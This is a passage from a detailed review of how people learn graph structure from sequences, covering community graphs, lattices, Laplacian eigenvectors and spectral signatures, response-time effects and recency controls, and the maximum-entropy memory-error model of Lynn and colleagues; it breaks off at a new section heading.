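# How people learn abstract graphs, and the spectral signature this leaves in behaviour and the brain

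## Graphs, random walks and the brain regions involved

Graph learning is the study of how people learn the pattern of connections between things they meet one after another, such as syllables in speech, notes in a melody or pages on the web. A graph is a set of items (nodes) and a set of links (edges) that join some of them in pairs. In *How humans learn and represent networks*, Lynn and Bassett (2020) pose the field's main question, which is how people learn a graph's large-scale arrangement when they only ever meet single items in sequence. Experiments suggest that people do learn it, because after watching such a sequence they treat items as near or far according to their positions on the graph, often without noticing that there is one. Whether this knowledge takes the form of the graph's smoothest eigenvectors is a harder question, and it requires some definitions first.

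### The fifteen-node community graph

The degree of a node is its number of links. A random walk starts at some node and moves at each step to a neighbour picked at random. The experimenter shows the item for each node as the walk reaches it. The transition matrix P gives the probability that each item is followed by each other item. If all links count equally, the walk moves from a node to each of its neighbours with probability 1 divided by the node's degree. The link distance between two nodes is the smallest number of links on a path between them.

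Older research on sequences mostly concerned the individual entries of that table. Lynn and Bassett describe the classic case, an experiment by Saffran and colleagues in which infants heard a continuous stream of four invented three-syllable words, such as "tudaro" and "bikuti". Within a word the next syllable was certain, but at the end of a word each possible next syllable had a probability of one third. The infants detected this drop in predictability, which is enough to find the word boundaries without knowing anything about the graph as a whole.

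*Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure* (Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) used a graph that removes the dip. It has 15 nodes in three communities of five, and every node has four links. Each community has three interior nodes, which are linked to every other node in the community. The remaining two are boundary nodes, which are not linked to each other. Each boundary node is linked to the three interior nodes and to one boundary node in a neighbouring community. Of the graph's 30 links, 27 are inside communities and three are between them.

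Every node has four links, so each possible transition has a probability of 0.25, whether it crosses a border between communities or stays inside one. Someone who tracked only these probabilities would notice no difference at the borders, and a theory in which people mark event boundaries by unpredictability alone gives no reason to expect one there. So if people respond differently at the borders, they must have learned something beyond the size of individual transition probabilities.

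The arrangement of zero and non-zero entries in the transition matrix reflects the communities. Two linked nodes in the same community have two or three neighbours in common, while two nodes linked across a border have none. The arrangement also affects random walks. On average, only one step in ten crosses a border, so a walk that enters a community shows about ten items from it before leaving, many of them repeats.

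Those repeats complicate the experiment because people respond faster to things they have seen recently, and an item in a newly entered community has usually been out of sight for longer. One remedy is to change the walk. In *Process reveals structure*, Karuza, Kahn and colleagues (2017) compared random walks with Eulerian paths, which use every link once, and Hamiltonian paths, which visit every node once, on the same graph. A Hamiltonian circuit of the community graph passes through each community in five consecutive items and repeats none of them. However, it also changes the task by making the remaining items easier to predict as the circuit nears its end.

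A second imperfection is that the graph's boundary and interior nodes have the same degree but differ in betweenness centrality, the fraction of shortest paths that pass through a node. Kahn, Karuza and colleagues (2017), in *Network constraints on learnability of probabilistic motor sequences*, found values of 0.22 for boundary nodes and 0.04 for the others. Slow responses at a boundary could in principle reflect that difference, and they acknowledged that they could not determine this from a single modular graph with two classes of node.

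In the experiments of Kahn and colleagues, participants saw a row of five squares and pressed the one or two keys that matched the highlighted squares. A graph with 15 nodes is also practical for this task, because five single keys and ten pairs make 15 responses, one for each node. The experimenters assigned responses to nodes at random, so responses from the same community had nothing systematic in common except their place in the sequence. Schapiro and colleagues likewise assigned abstract images to nodes at random.

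### The lattice as a comparison

Testing whether communities matter requires a graph that has none but matches the first graph in all its simpler properties. Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, used a grid of three by five nodes with its opposite edges joined. A walk that leaves on the right comes back on the left, and every node has four neighbours.

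| | Community graph | 3 × 5 lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and links | 15 and 30 | 15 and 30 |
| Links per node | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of each possible transition | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neighbours shared by two linked nodes | 2 or 3 inside a community, 0 across a border | 1 in the short direction, 0 in the long one |
| Mean link distance between two nodes | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Greatest link distance | 4 | 3 |

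The match is close, but two randomly chosen nodes are somewhat farther apart on the community graph because a route between communities must cross a border link. If people still anticipate items better on that graph, shorter routes cannot be the reason.

### The Laplacian and its eigenvectors

Suppose that each node has a number attached to it. It might be the average response time to that item, or the firing rate of one neuron while the item is on the screen. The Laplacian is a matrix that compares each node's number with those of its neighbours. For a graph of uniform degree it is

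$$L = I - P$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every number as it was, and P is the transition matrix. Multiplying by P replaces each node's number with the average over its neighbours, so L gives the difference between a node and the average of its neighbours. The formula is a special case of one in *Community detection in graphs* (2009), which also covers graphs of unequal degree. There are several versions of the Laplacian, and on graphs of unequal degree they can have different eigenvectors; on the two 15-node graphs they all have the same ones. The name, according to *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), comes from the matrix's formal likeness to the Laplace operator of continuous mathematics.

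An eigenvector of L is a pattern of numbers over the nodes that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. If the eigenvalue is small, each node's value is close to the average of its neighbours' values, and the pattern is smooth. *Graph Signal Processing* (2023) defines smoothness this way, as similarity between the values at neighbouring nodes. The smoothest pattern has the same value everywhere and an eigenvalue of zero. It contains no information about the graph's shape, so the interesting patterns start with the next smoothest. Patterns with larger eigenvalues switch between positive and negative more often from node to node, which is why *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) treats the eigenvalues as frequencies.

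The Laplacian L of a 15-node graph has 15 independent eigenvectors, and any pattern over the nodes is a weighted sum of them, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The transition matrix P has the same eigenvectors in the opposite order, because if L multiplies a pattern by λ, P multiplies it by 1 − λ. The "leading" eigenvectors of P are therefore the "smoothest" eigenvectors of L.

What the eigenvectors look like depends on the graph. If the three border links of the community graph were cut, it would fall into three separate pieces. A pattern that is constant on each piece would then not differ between neighbours, whatever the three constants are. Restoring the links changes such patterns only slightly. *A New Spectral Clustering Algorithm* (2017) uses this argument to explain why computer scientists can find clusters from eigenvectors, and illustrates it with three clusters of four nodes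 each.

On the 15-node graph the result is nearly flat within communities, with some give at the borders. One of the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors, scaled so that its largest value is 1, has these values:

- In the first community, 1.00 at the interior nodes and 0.78 at both boundary nodes.
- In each of the other two, −0.50 at the interior nodes, −0.20 at the boundary node that faces the first community and −0.58 at the one that faces the third.

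A second eigenvector, exactly as smooth as the first, separates the two communities that the first treats alike. Any mixture of the two eigenvectors is equally smooth, so a brain or a model could match the plane they span but cannot be expected to match either eigenvector by itself. In that plane, the three communities sit at the corners of a triangle.

On a ring, where each node links only to the nodes on either side, the eigenvectors are waves. *Graph Frequency Analysis of Brain Signals* (2015) notes that decomposing a pattern on a ring into these waves is the ordinary Fourier transform. The smoothest non-constant waves rise and fall once around the ring, and the next smoothest do so twice. The three-by-five lattice behaves similarly. Its smoothest pair are single waves along the direction of length five, with the three nodes at each position sharing one value. One of these waves takes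 the values 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, then returns to its start. Kahn and colleagues describe their lattice both as a grid that wraps around and as similar to a ring lattice, in which each node links to the nearest few on a ring. These are different graphs, and on a ring lattice the slowest wave would pass through all 15 nodes in turn.

### What a spectral signature would be

A code here gives each item a list of numbers, such as the activity of many neurons or a person's expectations about every possible next item. Each number in the list varies across the nodes, and this pattern can be broken down into eigenvectors. The code has a spectral signature if the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors account for most of the differences between items and the rapidly varying ones account for little.

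That is a stronger claim than "linked items become similar", as the community graph shows. In the plane of its two smoothest eigenvectors, on the same scale as above, the two boundary nodes of one community are 0.44 apart, although they are not linked (their link distance is 2). Two boundary nodes linked across a border (link distance 1) are 1.14 apart. A code based on link distance therefore ranks these pairs by distance in the opposite order to a spectral code.

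The same graph is much less useful for distinguishing a spectral code from a simple label. A learner who stored only each item's group would also place items from one community together and items from different communities apart. The only difference is that a spectral code shifts boundary nodes towards the neighbouring community, which would take precise measurements to detect. Rings and lattices are a better test because they have no groups to label and a spectral code predicts a graded wave. Evidence from the community graph alone can therefore show that people have learned its large-scale structure without showing that they have learned its eigenvectors.

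### Cognitive maps and the regions that may hold them

The idea that brains store relations in a map-like form predates these experiments. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in *Cognitive maps in rats and men* (1948) that a rat in a maze learns the layout and not merely a chain of turns. He called that knowledge a cognitive map. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* that the map is in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe. O'Keefe had already found place cells there, neurons that fire when a rat is at one particular spot. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice over the floor.

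Eigenvectors entered this discussion mainly because of grid cells, whose firing patterns repeat at even distances and so look like the wave-shaped eigenvectors of a lattice. A grid cell usually fires at several places across a room, so its firing pattern resembles a higher-frequency eigenvector rather than one of the smoothest.

Researchers now use "cognitive map" for abstract graphs too. In *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, participants learned graphs of 36 pictures, each with six links, from random walks with no physical space involved. Whether the brain uses the same machinery for such graphs as for rooms is an empirical question, but the hippocampus is a plausible candidate for other reasons. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review evidence that it extracts regularities across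 experiences as well as storing single episodes. These functions conflict because the hippocampus has to keep similar episodes distinct, but regularities emerge only where experiences overlap.

Their proposed solution divides the work between two routes that begin in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with input and receives its output. The longer route, through the dentate gyrus and CA3 subregions, keeps episodes separate. A direct route to the CA1 subregion learns more gradually and lets related items share neurons. Schapiro helped build the model that the review assesses, so the review is not neutral, but some of the support for the model comes from patients. One person with damage specific to the dentate gyrus could still learn regularities in sequences, whereas in two studies people with amnesia from wider damage performed at or near chance. Both studies tested them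 after the sequence had ended, so they may have learned the regularities and then lost them. The hippocampus is also not always involved. Several imaging studies with spoken syllables found activity in the temporal and frontal cortex instead.

The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, receives direct connections from the hippocampus. Researchers associate it with knowledge that carries over from one situation to another, so it is a natural place to look for a representation of the structure shared by two graphs with entirely different items.

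## How behaviour reveals learned graph structure

People who have not noticed a graph cannot describe it, so experimenters use their behaviour to infer what they have learned. In some experiments, participants watch a sequence and mark where it seems to break. In others, they respond to every item as fast as they can, and the experimenters compare response times at different places on the graph.

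### Marking natural breaks

Schapiro and colleagues showed people an abstract image every 1.5 seconds for 35 minutes, in an order set by a random walk on the 15-node community graph. Participants then watched more images and pressed a key whenever they felt that the sequence had reached a natural breaking point. The first experiment had 30 participants, according to *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, a later paper that simulates the result. None of them had seen the graph or been given a hint about communities. They pressed more often when the walk crossed into a new community than when it stayed in the same one, and a second experiment also found that people reliably parsed the sequence at community borders.

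A participant could produce this pattern without learning anything about communities, by pressing the key whenever an image had not appeared for a while. Schapiro and colleagues therefore mixed Hamiltonian paths into the test sequence, where an image from a new community has been absent no longer than the image before it. According to Karuza and colleagues, Schapiro's group concluded that people can find the borders between communities however the walk moves through the graph.

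Benjamin and colleagues faced the same objection when they used sounds in the task, in *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network structure* (2023). They took key presses at community borders as evidence that listeners had learned the communities. A reviewer argued that the presses could occur "without there having been any learning", because listeners adapt to sounds that repeat within a community and then hear a less familiar one at the border. The reviewer also suspected that the data varied too much between participants to tell the paper's models apart, since some make very similar predictions.

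Benjamin and colleagues conclude that listeners prune and complete the network behind a sequence, meaning that they discount links that exist and add links that the sequence never contained. If listeners do both, they should systematically misjudge individual transitions. Key presses at borders are only indirect evidence of this.

One attempt to repeat the parsing result failed. After a 35-minute exposure phase, Karuza and colleagues asked online participants to mark natural breaks, and then to pick the odd one out of three images, two of which came from the same community. Participants showed no learning on either test, although they had slowed down at the borders between communities during the exposure phase. The researchers had to discard data from more than a fifth of participants, and they blamed fatigue and the lack of a bonus for good performance in these two tests. They regard the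 result as largely uninterpretable, which seems fair, but it does mean that the parsing effect is not robust enough to appear in an inattentive online sample.

### Slower responses at the borders

During the exposure phase of that experiment, 60 people, 20 for each type of walk, saw about 1,400 abstract images and pressed one key if an image was in its usual orientation and another if it was rotated. The rotation was unrelated to the graph. Karuza and colleagues compared the response to the first image in a new community with the response to the image just before it. Slower responses at these transitions between communities are called cross-cluster surprisal.

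Both images belong to boundary nodes, so the difference in betweenness centrality between boundary and interior nodes cannot explain the slowdown. *Functional brain network architecture supporting the learning of social networks in humans* (2019) uses the same measure, again with rotation judgements, to compare how well people learn networks of social and non-social images.

Responses slowed at crossings between communities on random walks and on Eulerian paths, which use every link once, and the two groups did not differ reliably. The size of the slowdown did not change detectably over the session, so it must have developed early. Karuza and colleagues found no slowdown on Hamiltonian paths, where the regression coefficient for entering a community was 2.3, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 19.4 on random walks. They concluded that people need to encounter the same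 connections repeatedly, close together in time, before they form expectations about a community.

Kahn and colleagues found the effect in their key-pressing task, in which thirty people made 1,500 responses on the community graph. Responses became almost 500 ms faster with practice, and were 64 ms slower across community borders than inside communities (95% confidence interval 29 to 98 ms). Two-key responses were 229 ms slower than one-key responses, which could have obscured this smaller difference, so the experimenters included the key combination in the regression.

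The estimate from Lynn and colleagues is smaller but more precise. They analysed 173 people on the community graph, excluding each person's first 500 responses and controlling for the number of steps since the current item last appeared. People responded 35 ms more slowly to transitions between communities than to transitions within them, and their error rate was about 0.4 percentage points higher. Slowing down to be careful should have reduced errors, so caution is unlikely to explain the slower responses.

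These two results are not independent, because Lynn and colleagues almost certainly reanalysed Kahn and colleagues' data. Lynn and colleagues list 101 people who saw the community graph but not the lattice, 113 who saw the lattice but not the community graph, and 72 who saw both. The groups in Kahn and colleagues' first and third experiments add up to the same three numbers. The 30 people behind the 64 ms estimate are therefore almost certainly among the 173 behind the 35 ms estimate. The independent support for cross-cluster surprisal comes from Karuza's experiment with images and from a new experiment with Hamiltonian paths that Lynn and colleagues ran on 120 other people.

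A third analysis from this line of work helps show how large the 35 ms slowdown at border crossings is. On random graphs, some nodes have more links than others, so some transitions are more probable than others. The surprisal of a transition is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits, so a transition with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), the responses of 177 people slowed by 26 ms per additional bit. At that rate, 35 ms corresponds to about 1.3 bits, so people responded to a border crossing roughly as if its probability were 0.10 rather than the actual 0.25.

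Surprise is one possible explanation for the slowdown. Kahn and colleagues point out that people are also slow at the start of a practised chunk of movements, as if they had to prepare the whole chunk. People also slow down when they switch tasks, even when they know the switch is coming, and each community could act like a small task with its own set of responses. Both of these explanations require people to know which items belong together, but not to expect items in their current community more strongly than others.

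### Controls for recently seen items

The more serious rival explanation is recency, since people respond faster to items they have seen recently. On a long random walk, an item reached from another community last appeared 25 steps earlier on average, compared with about 14 steps for an item reached from inside its own community. In the regression by Lynn and colleagues, each additional step since an item last appeared added 1.4 ms to the response time, so the 11-step difference accounts for about 16 ms. Their estimate of 35 ms is the effect that remains after the regression controls for recency.

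The correction assumes that each additional step since an item last appeared has the same effect, but the benefit of repetition may be largest in the first few steps and then fade. If so, a linear correction cannot fully remove that benefit. The researchers therefore tried several other controls.

| Control | Cross-cluster surprisal that remains |
|---|---|
| Karuza: regression terms for steps since the last appearance and for appearances in the last 10 steps | about 58% of the average slowdown |
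| Karuza: Hamiltonian paths throughout | none detected |
| Kahn: 500 Hamiltonian steps after 1,500 random steps | 7 ms, not significant (interval −13 to 27 ms) |
| Lynn: only items that last appeared a given number of steps ago | significant at every gap tested except 8 |
| Lynn: only items with a given number of appearances in the last 10 steps | significant except at two appearances |
| Lynn: Hamiltonian stretches of 15 steps among random walks | 36 ms |
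| Lynn: the same stretches, after the first border crossing in each | 28 ms |

The analysis by fixed gaps is the most convincing of the controls on random walks. It compares crossings with other transitions when both bring back an item after the same absence, so it makes no assumption about how the benefit of repetition fades. The effect also remained for items that had been away for 10 steps or more, where recency should matter little. (A gap of three steps is missing from the analysis because nodes on either side of a border share no neighbours, so a walk cannot return to an item across a border in exactly three steps.)

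The Hamiltonian results conflict. Schapiro and colleagues also measured response times and, like Karuza and colleagues, found slower responses at borders on random walks but not on Hamiltonian paths. Schapiro's group attributed the slowdown to repetition and relied on the key presses as evidence instead. Karuza's group disagreed, partly because the difference between their random and Hamiltonian groups shrank by about half but remained after they controlled for recent exposure. They also noted that Schapiro's participants had already spent 35 minutes on random walks and then saw the two kinds of walk mixed together, so one could have affected the other.

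Kahn and colleagues taught 59 people the graph with random walks before switching to Hamiltonian ones, and the slowdown at border links shrank to 7 ms. Still, people who slowed more on the random walk also tended to slow more on the Hamiltonian walk (r = 0.8). The same correlation could arise if some people's border links happened to need awkward finger movements, so Kahn and colleagues relabelled random links as border links and found that the correlation was specific to the real ones.

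Part of the conflict may come from the Hamiltonian walks, because removing the repeats also changes the transition probabilities. When the walk has visited the rest of a community and reaches its last boundary node, the only item that can follow is in the next community. After the crossing, three items are possible. The crossing is therefore one of the most predictable steps in the sequence, and someone who learned this would respond to it faster, which would hide a slowdown caused by the communities.

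Lynn and colleagues designed their second experiment to avoid this. After 700 steps of random walk, participants went through eight rounds of 85 random steps and 15 Hamiltonian steps. Each person had one fixed Hamiltonian circuit, but its starting node depended on where the random walk had stopped, and its direction was random. The frequent random stretches helped people retain what they had learned about the graph. The slowdown was 36 ms. However, the last items of a random stretch usually come from the same community as the first items of the Hamiltonian stretch, so a small recency effect remains. When Lynn and colleagues removed everything before the first crossing in each Hamiltonian stretch, the estimate fell to 28 ms (p = 0.043). The effect also weakened as people went through more of these stretches, as it would if they were adjusting to the new probabilities.

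Recency therefore explains part of cross-cluster surprisal but probably not all of it. The main evidence for an effect beyond recency is the fixed-gap analysis, since three of the four tests with Hamiltonian walks found no reliable slowdown and the strictest version of the fourth is only just significant.

### The community graph against the lattice

If communities help people anticipate items, responses should be faster overall on the community graph than on a lattice with the same number of nodes and links. Lynn and colleagues found that responses were 23 ms faster on the community graph and named this the modular-lattice effect. The difference fell to 16 ms when they included the first 500 responses. People made errors about equally often on both graphs. According to the paper's supplement, the estimate comes from the 72 people who saw both graphs, but the reported degrees of freedom match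 the number of responses from all 286 participants.

Recency is a subtler problem. A random walk visits every node equally often on both graphs, so the average gap between appearances of an item is 15 steps on both, but the gaps are distributed differently. An item returns after exactly three steps about 13% of the time on the community graph, compared with 3% on the lattice. If repetition speeds responses most when the gap is short, people would respond faster on the community graph even if they had learned nothing about it. A regression term that is linear in the gap would not correct for this.

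The fixed-gap analysis gives weaker evidence for this effect than for cross-cluster surprisal. Lynn and colleagues found a significant advantage for the community graph at most gaps, but not at gaps of 3, 9, or 10 and above. When they instead grouped items by how often they had appeared in the last 10 steps, two of the four comparisons were significant. The lack of a clear effect at long gaps is a concern because recency has the least influence there, so learned expectations should stand out.

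Kahn and colleagues' within-person comparisons show a similar pattern, as expected if the data are the same. People responded faster on the community graph than on the lattice, and 35 ms faster than on random graphs. Response times on the lattice and on random graphs did not differ reliably. The comparison with random graphs is weaker evidence about the effect of communities, because nodes in those graphs had between one and nine links, so transition probabilities also varied.

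Experiments with random graphs also show that exposure can hide an effect of structure. People responded faster to nodes with many links, which come up more often. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for the number of visits, the relation reversed, and people were slower on nodes with many links and on nodes with high betweenness centrality. The two properties were closely correlated in these graphs, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Lynn and colleagues found that people also responded more slowly after a node with many links, which is consistent with people dividing their expectations among more possible successors.

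### Jumps that people had never seen

None of this requires people to know how far apart two items are. Someone could slow down at borders after learning only which items go together, and it is easy to show that people learn pairs. In one of Kahn and colleagues' experiments, 109 people made 1,500 responses on one of the three types of graph and then 500 on a graph in which every item could follow every other. They were 26 ms slower on the new transitions than on those they had practised. Remembering which pairs they had seen would be enough to produce this result.

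To test whether people learn more than pairs of nodes, Lynn and colleagues placed 15 nodes in a circle and linked each one to the nearest two on either side. This graph has no communities, and every permitted transition again has a probability of 0.25. Seventy-eight people made 1,500 responses. The sequence followed the links for the first 500 responses, and the experimenters scattered 50 jumps between unlinked nodes among the remaining 1,000. Twenty of these jumps covered a distance of two links, 20 covered three and 10 covered four.

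Responses were 38 ms slower than normal after short jumps (distance two) and 63 ms slower after longer ones. In a direct comparison, responses were 28 ms slower after long jumps than after short ones (p = 0.011). A learner who only counted pairs would have a count of zero for both kinds of jump and should find them equally surprising. People must therefore have learned something that makes some unfamiliar pairs seem closer than others, and on this graph the difference cannot come from group membership.

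People may still have learned only fairly local structure. Two nodes at distance two often appear in the sequence with one item between them. Someone who remembered such pairs would find jumps of distance two less surprising, even without knowing the ring as a whole. Lynn and colleagues concluded that people learn the distances between all nodes, but their comparison grouped distances three and four together. It therefore shows that distance two differs from greater distances, but not that responses keep slowing as distance grows. Continued slowing would be harder to explain by memory for items two steps apart.

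Recency is also harder to exclude on the ring, because a jump usually lands on an item that has not appeared recently. In 69% of jumps, the item had been absent for more than 10 steps. When Lynn and colleagues sorted the jumps by length of absence, people responded significantly more slowly to long jumps than to short ones in two of seven ranges. When they sorted the jumps by how often the item had appeared in the last 10 steps, they found no significant difference. Each person saw only 50 jumps, so these tests could easily miss a real effect, and Lynn and colleagues call the resulting evidence tentative.

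A ring is a better test of a spectral code than the community graph. The ring's two smoothest waves together place its 15 nodes evenly around a circle. Long jumps cover more of that circle than short ones, so a spectral code predicts the 28 ms difference, but so does a code based on link distance.

The two codes give different distances for the short jumps. Jumps of three and four places around the ring both have a link distance of two, but in the plane of the two waves, on a circle of radius 1, a jump of three places covers a distance of 1.18 and a jump of four covers 1.49. If people responded more slowly to jumps of four places than to jumps of three, link distance could not explain the difference. With 20 short jumps per person, the experiment would have needed many more participants to detect a difference of that size.

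## Memory errors and the maximum-entropy model

A learner who simply counts transitions would not slow down at community borders. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times that item j has followed item i. The learner's estimate of the probability of going from i to j is then

$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

which is the share of all departures from i that went to j. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate. It contains errors because the sequence is finite, but they scatter evenly around the true value for every link. To explain why people slow down at borders, Lynn and colleagues needed an error that depends on the shape of the graph. In their notation, A is the transition matrix (the P of the Laplacian L = I − P), Â is the learner's estimate of it, and P stands for a probability of recall.

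### Linking the new item to the wrong predecessor

Each time an item appears, the counting learner adds 1 to the count for the pair formed by the previous item and the new one. This requires remembering the previous item. Lynn and colleagues suppose that the learner sometimes recalls an earlier one instead. With probability P(Δt), the learner recalls the item that came Δt steps before the true predecessor, so P(0) is the probability of getting it right. On average, the count then changes by

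$$\tilde{n}_{ij}(t+1) = \tilde{n}_{ij}(t) + \sum_{\Delta t} P(\Delta t)\,[x_{t-\Delta t} = i]\,[x_{t+1} = j]$$

where $x_t$ is the item at step t and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that items a, b and c appear in turn, followed by d. A perfect learner adds 1 to the count for c followed by d. The error-prone learner adds P(0) to that count, P(1) to the count for b followed by d, and P(2) to the count for a followed by d.

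These misplaced counts reflect the structure of the graph. On the community graph, a, b, c and d probably all come from one community, so most of the errors strengthen associations inside it. Forgetting observed transitions at random is instead equivalent to seeing a shorter sequence, which makes the learner's estimate noisier without favouring any kind of link.

### The cost of remembering precisely

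The model still needs a formula for P(Δt). Lynn and colleagues derive one by assuming that the brain trades accuracy against mental effort. They measure inaccuracy by the average size of the error, E = Σ P(Δt) Δt. For effort they use the negative of the entropy S = −Σ P(Δt) log P(Δt), which is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A memory that always returns the same position in the sequence has an entropy of zero, and a vaguer memory has higher entropy and costs less. The total cost is

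$$F = \beta E - S$$

Physicists call a quantity of this form a free energy. The number β sets the importance of accuracy relative to effort.

To find the cheapest distribution, one varies each P(Δt) while keeping their sum equal to 1. At the minimum, β Δt + log P(Δt) must have the same value for every Δt, which gives

$$P(\Delta t) = (1 - e^{-\beta})\,e^{-\beta \Delta t}$$

Each additional step back therefore multiplies the probability by the same factor, $e^{-\beta}$. This distribution has the greatest entropy of all those with the same average error, hence the name "maximum-entropy model".

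### What the learner ends up expecting

After a very long random walk, the estimate no longer depends on the particular sequence. An item recalled from Δt steps too early is separated from the new item by Δt + 1 steps of the walk. The matrix power $A^{\Delta t+1}$ gives the probability of going from one item to another in that many steps, so the long-run estimate is an average of these powers, weighted by P(Δt):

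$$\hat{A} = \sum_{\Delta t} P(\Delta t)\,A^{\Delta t+1} = (1 - e^{-\beta})\,A\,(I - e^{-\beta}A)^{-1}$$

The second equality holds because the sum is a geometric series. The formula equals the successor representation up to a constant factor. The successor representation encodes, for each current state, the expected future visits to every state.

If β is very large, the learner always recalls the right item and Â equals A. As β approaches zero, the learner becomes equally likely to recall any past item, so the estimate approaches 1/15 for every pair and no longer reflects the graph's structure. Between these extremes, communities stand out because a walk's exact position quickly becomes hard to predict, but the walk is slow to leave its community. A visit to a community lasts about ten items on average, while the average recall error at β = 0.30 is about three steps, so most mistaken recalls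 return an item from the same community.

The effect is easy to see from a boundary node. In one step, the walk can go to its neighbour across the border with probability 0.25 but cannot reach the other boundary node of its own community. In two steps the situation reverses. The probability of reaching the other boundary node is 3/16, because the walk can go through any of the three interior nodes, and the probability of being at the neighbour across the border is zero. The formula combines walks of all lengths:

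| Next item, starting from a boundary node | True probability | Estimate at β = 0.30 | Estimate at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each interior node of its own community | 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.104 |
| Its neighbour across the border | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.074 |
| The other boundary node of its own community | 0 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| The same item again | 0 | 0.110 | 0.092 |
| All ten nodes of the other communities together | 0.25 | 0.304 | 0.510 |

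At β = 0.30, the learner expects a real transition across the border only slightly more than an impossible one inside the community. At β = 0.05, the impossible transition seems more likely than the real one. The two estimates are equal when $e^{-\beta}$ = 0.8, or β ≈ 0.22. A sufficiently inaccurate learner should therefore find some transitions that never occurred more familiar than others that occurred often.

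Benjamin and colleagues tested this prediction in their listening experiments. The graphs had 12 sounds in two communities of six, and two of the three versions lacked some links inside communities. After two rounds of listening, 727 people chose which of two four-sound sequences fitted better with what they had heard. They accepted new transitions inside a community as readily as ones they had heard. In the version with one missing link per sound, they found these new transitions more familiar than the transitions they had heard between communities. With two missing links per sound, the difference was marginal.

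The other half of the prediction had less support because people significantly discounted the familiar crossings in only one of the three versions. Across all conditions, the maximum-entropy model's predictions correlated with the choices at about 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.84 that Benjamin and colleagues estimated was possible given the noise in their data. But hitting time, the average number of steps a random walk takes from one node to another, fitted equally well, which supports one reviewer's doubt that the data were sufficient to distinguish the models.

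### Fitting individual people

To apply the model to key presses, Lynn and colleagues assumed that response time falls linearly as an item becomes more expected. They removed the effects of practice, recency and key combination, then fitted β and the line's slope and intercept to each sequence of responses. They had 358 sequences from 286 people. The best fit was a perfect learner for 40 sequences and a learner with no knowledge of the graph for 73. In the other 245, β averaged 0.30.

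Individual values of β are distributed very unevenly around that average. *Optimizing the Human Learnability of Abstract Network Representations* (Qian, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of only about 0.05 in these experiments. Benjamin and colleagues took 0.06 as the earlier estimate and found that it fit their listeners too. The right-hand column of the table may therefore describe a typical person better than the column for β = 0.30.

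The fitted slope averaged −735 ms, so an item that a person fully expected would get a response 735 ms faster than one that the person did not expect at all. Multiplying this slope by the differences in expectation at β = 0.30 gives a rough idea of how large the effects in the experiments should be:

| Comparison | Model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Border crossings against transitions inside communities | 47 ms | 35 ms |
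| Lattice against community graph | 33 ms | 23 ms |
| Short jumps on the ring against permitted transitions | 62 ms | 38 ms |
| Long jumps on the ring against short ones | 26 ms | 28 ms |

The predicted effects are about the right size, although the model overestimates three of the four. The first two rows are a weak test because the slope and β come from the same data as the observed effects. The ring rows are a better test because those responses came from 78 other people. All four rows combine averages that may not describe any single person, because someone with a low β needs a steeper slope to produce the same slowdown.

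At β = 0.30, the model also predicts that responses will be about 15 ms slower after jumps of four places around the ring than after jumps of three, even though both have the same link distance. This is because there are two ways to cover three places in two steps (one place and then two, or the reverse) but only one way to cover four. The published analysis did not compare these jumps.

There is weaker evidence for the model's prediction that people respond faster to nodes with many links. The model predicts this because a blurred estimate favours items that appear often. Lynn and colleagues found a weak correlation in this direction on random graphs (−0.10), but Kahn and colleagues' control for exposure suggests that the correlation may reflect only how often people had seen each node.

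### Comparison with explicit memory for longer gaps

People could also become sensitive to communities without making errors, by keeping separate and accurate counts of which items follow each other after one step, two steps and so on. Lynn and colleagues compared their model with three versions of this idea. The first-order version predicts response times from one-step counts alone, the second-order adds two-step counts, and the third-order adds three-step counts. Each set of counts has its own fitted weight.

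On random walks, the maximum-entropy model had the smallest average prediction error. It also had the best average Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The second-order model has as many parameters as the maximum-entropy model and the third-order model has one more, so extra parameters do not explain the maximum-entropy model's advantage.

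The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the first-order model in raw error means little, because the first-order model is the special case with infinite β, so the more general model cannot fit worse. The maximum-entropy model's slope of −735 ms is also much steeper than the largest one in the third-order model, −135 ms. Blurred expectations vary over a narrow range, so they need a steep slope to account for the same difference in milliseconds. Lynn and colleagues take the steeper slope as a sign of stronger prediction, but the error and BIC scores are better evidence.

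The comparison does not show whether memory errors are what lead people to link items across longer gaps. The third-order model ignores gaps of more than three steps, which carry 41% of the total weight in the maximum-entropy model at β = 0.30 and 86% at β = 0.05. The result may therefore mean only that people combine information over more than three steps. A better comparison would be with an error-free learner that used equally long gaps and a decay of some other shape.

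The second experiment, which mixed Hamiltonian stretches into a random walk, was less favourable to the maximum-entropy model. Of its 120 participants, 20 fitted best as perfect learners and 19 as having learned nothing, while the other 81 had an average β of 0.61. The model had a lower BIC than the second- and third-order models, but the first-order model had the lowest, so during these stretches allowing for memory errors did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. The stretches contained only 120 items per person, which left little data for estimating β, but they also have the strictest control for recency in the data.

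### Measuring the errors directly

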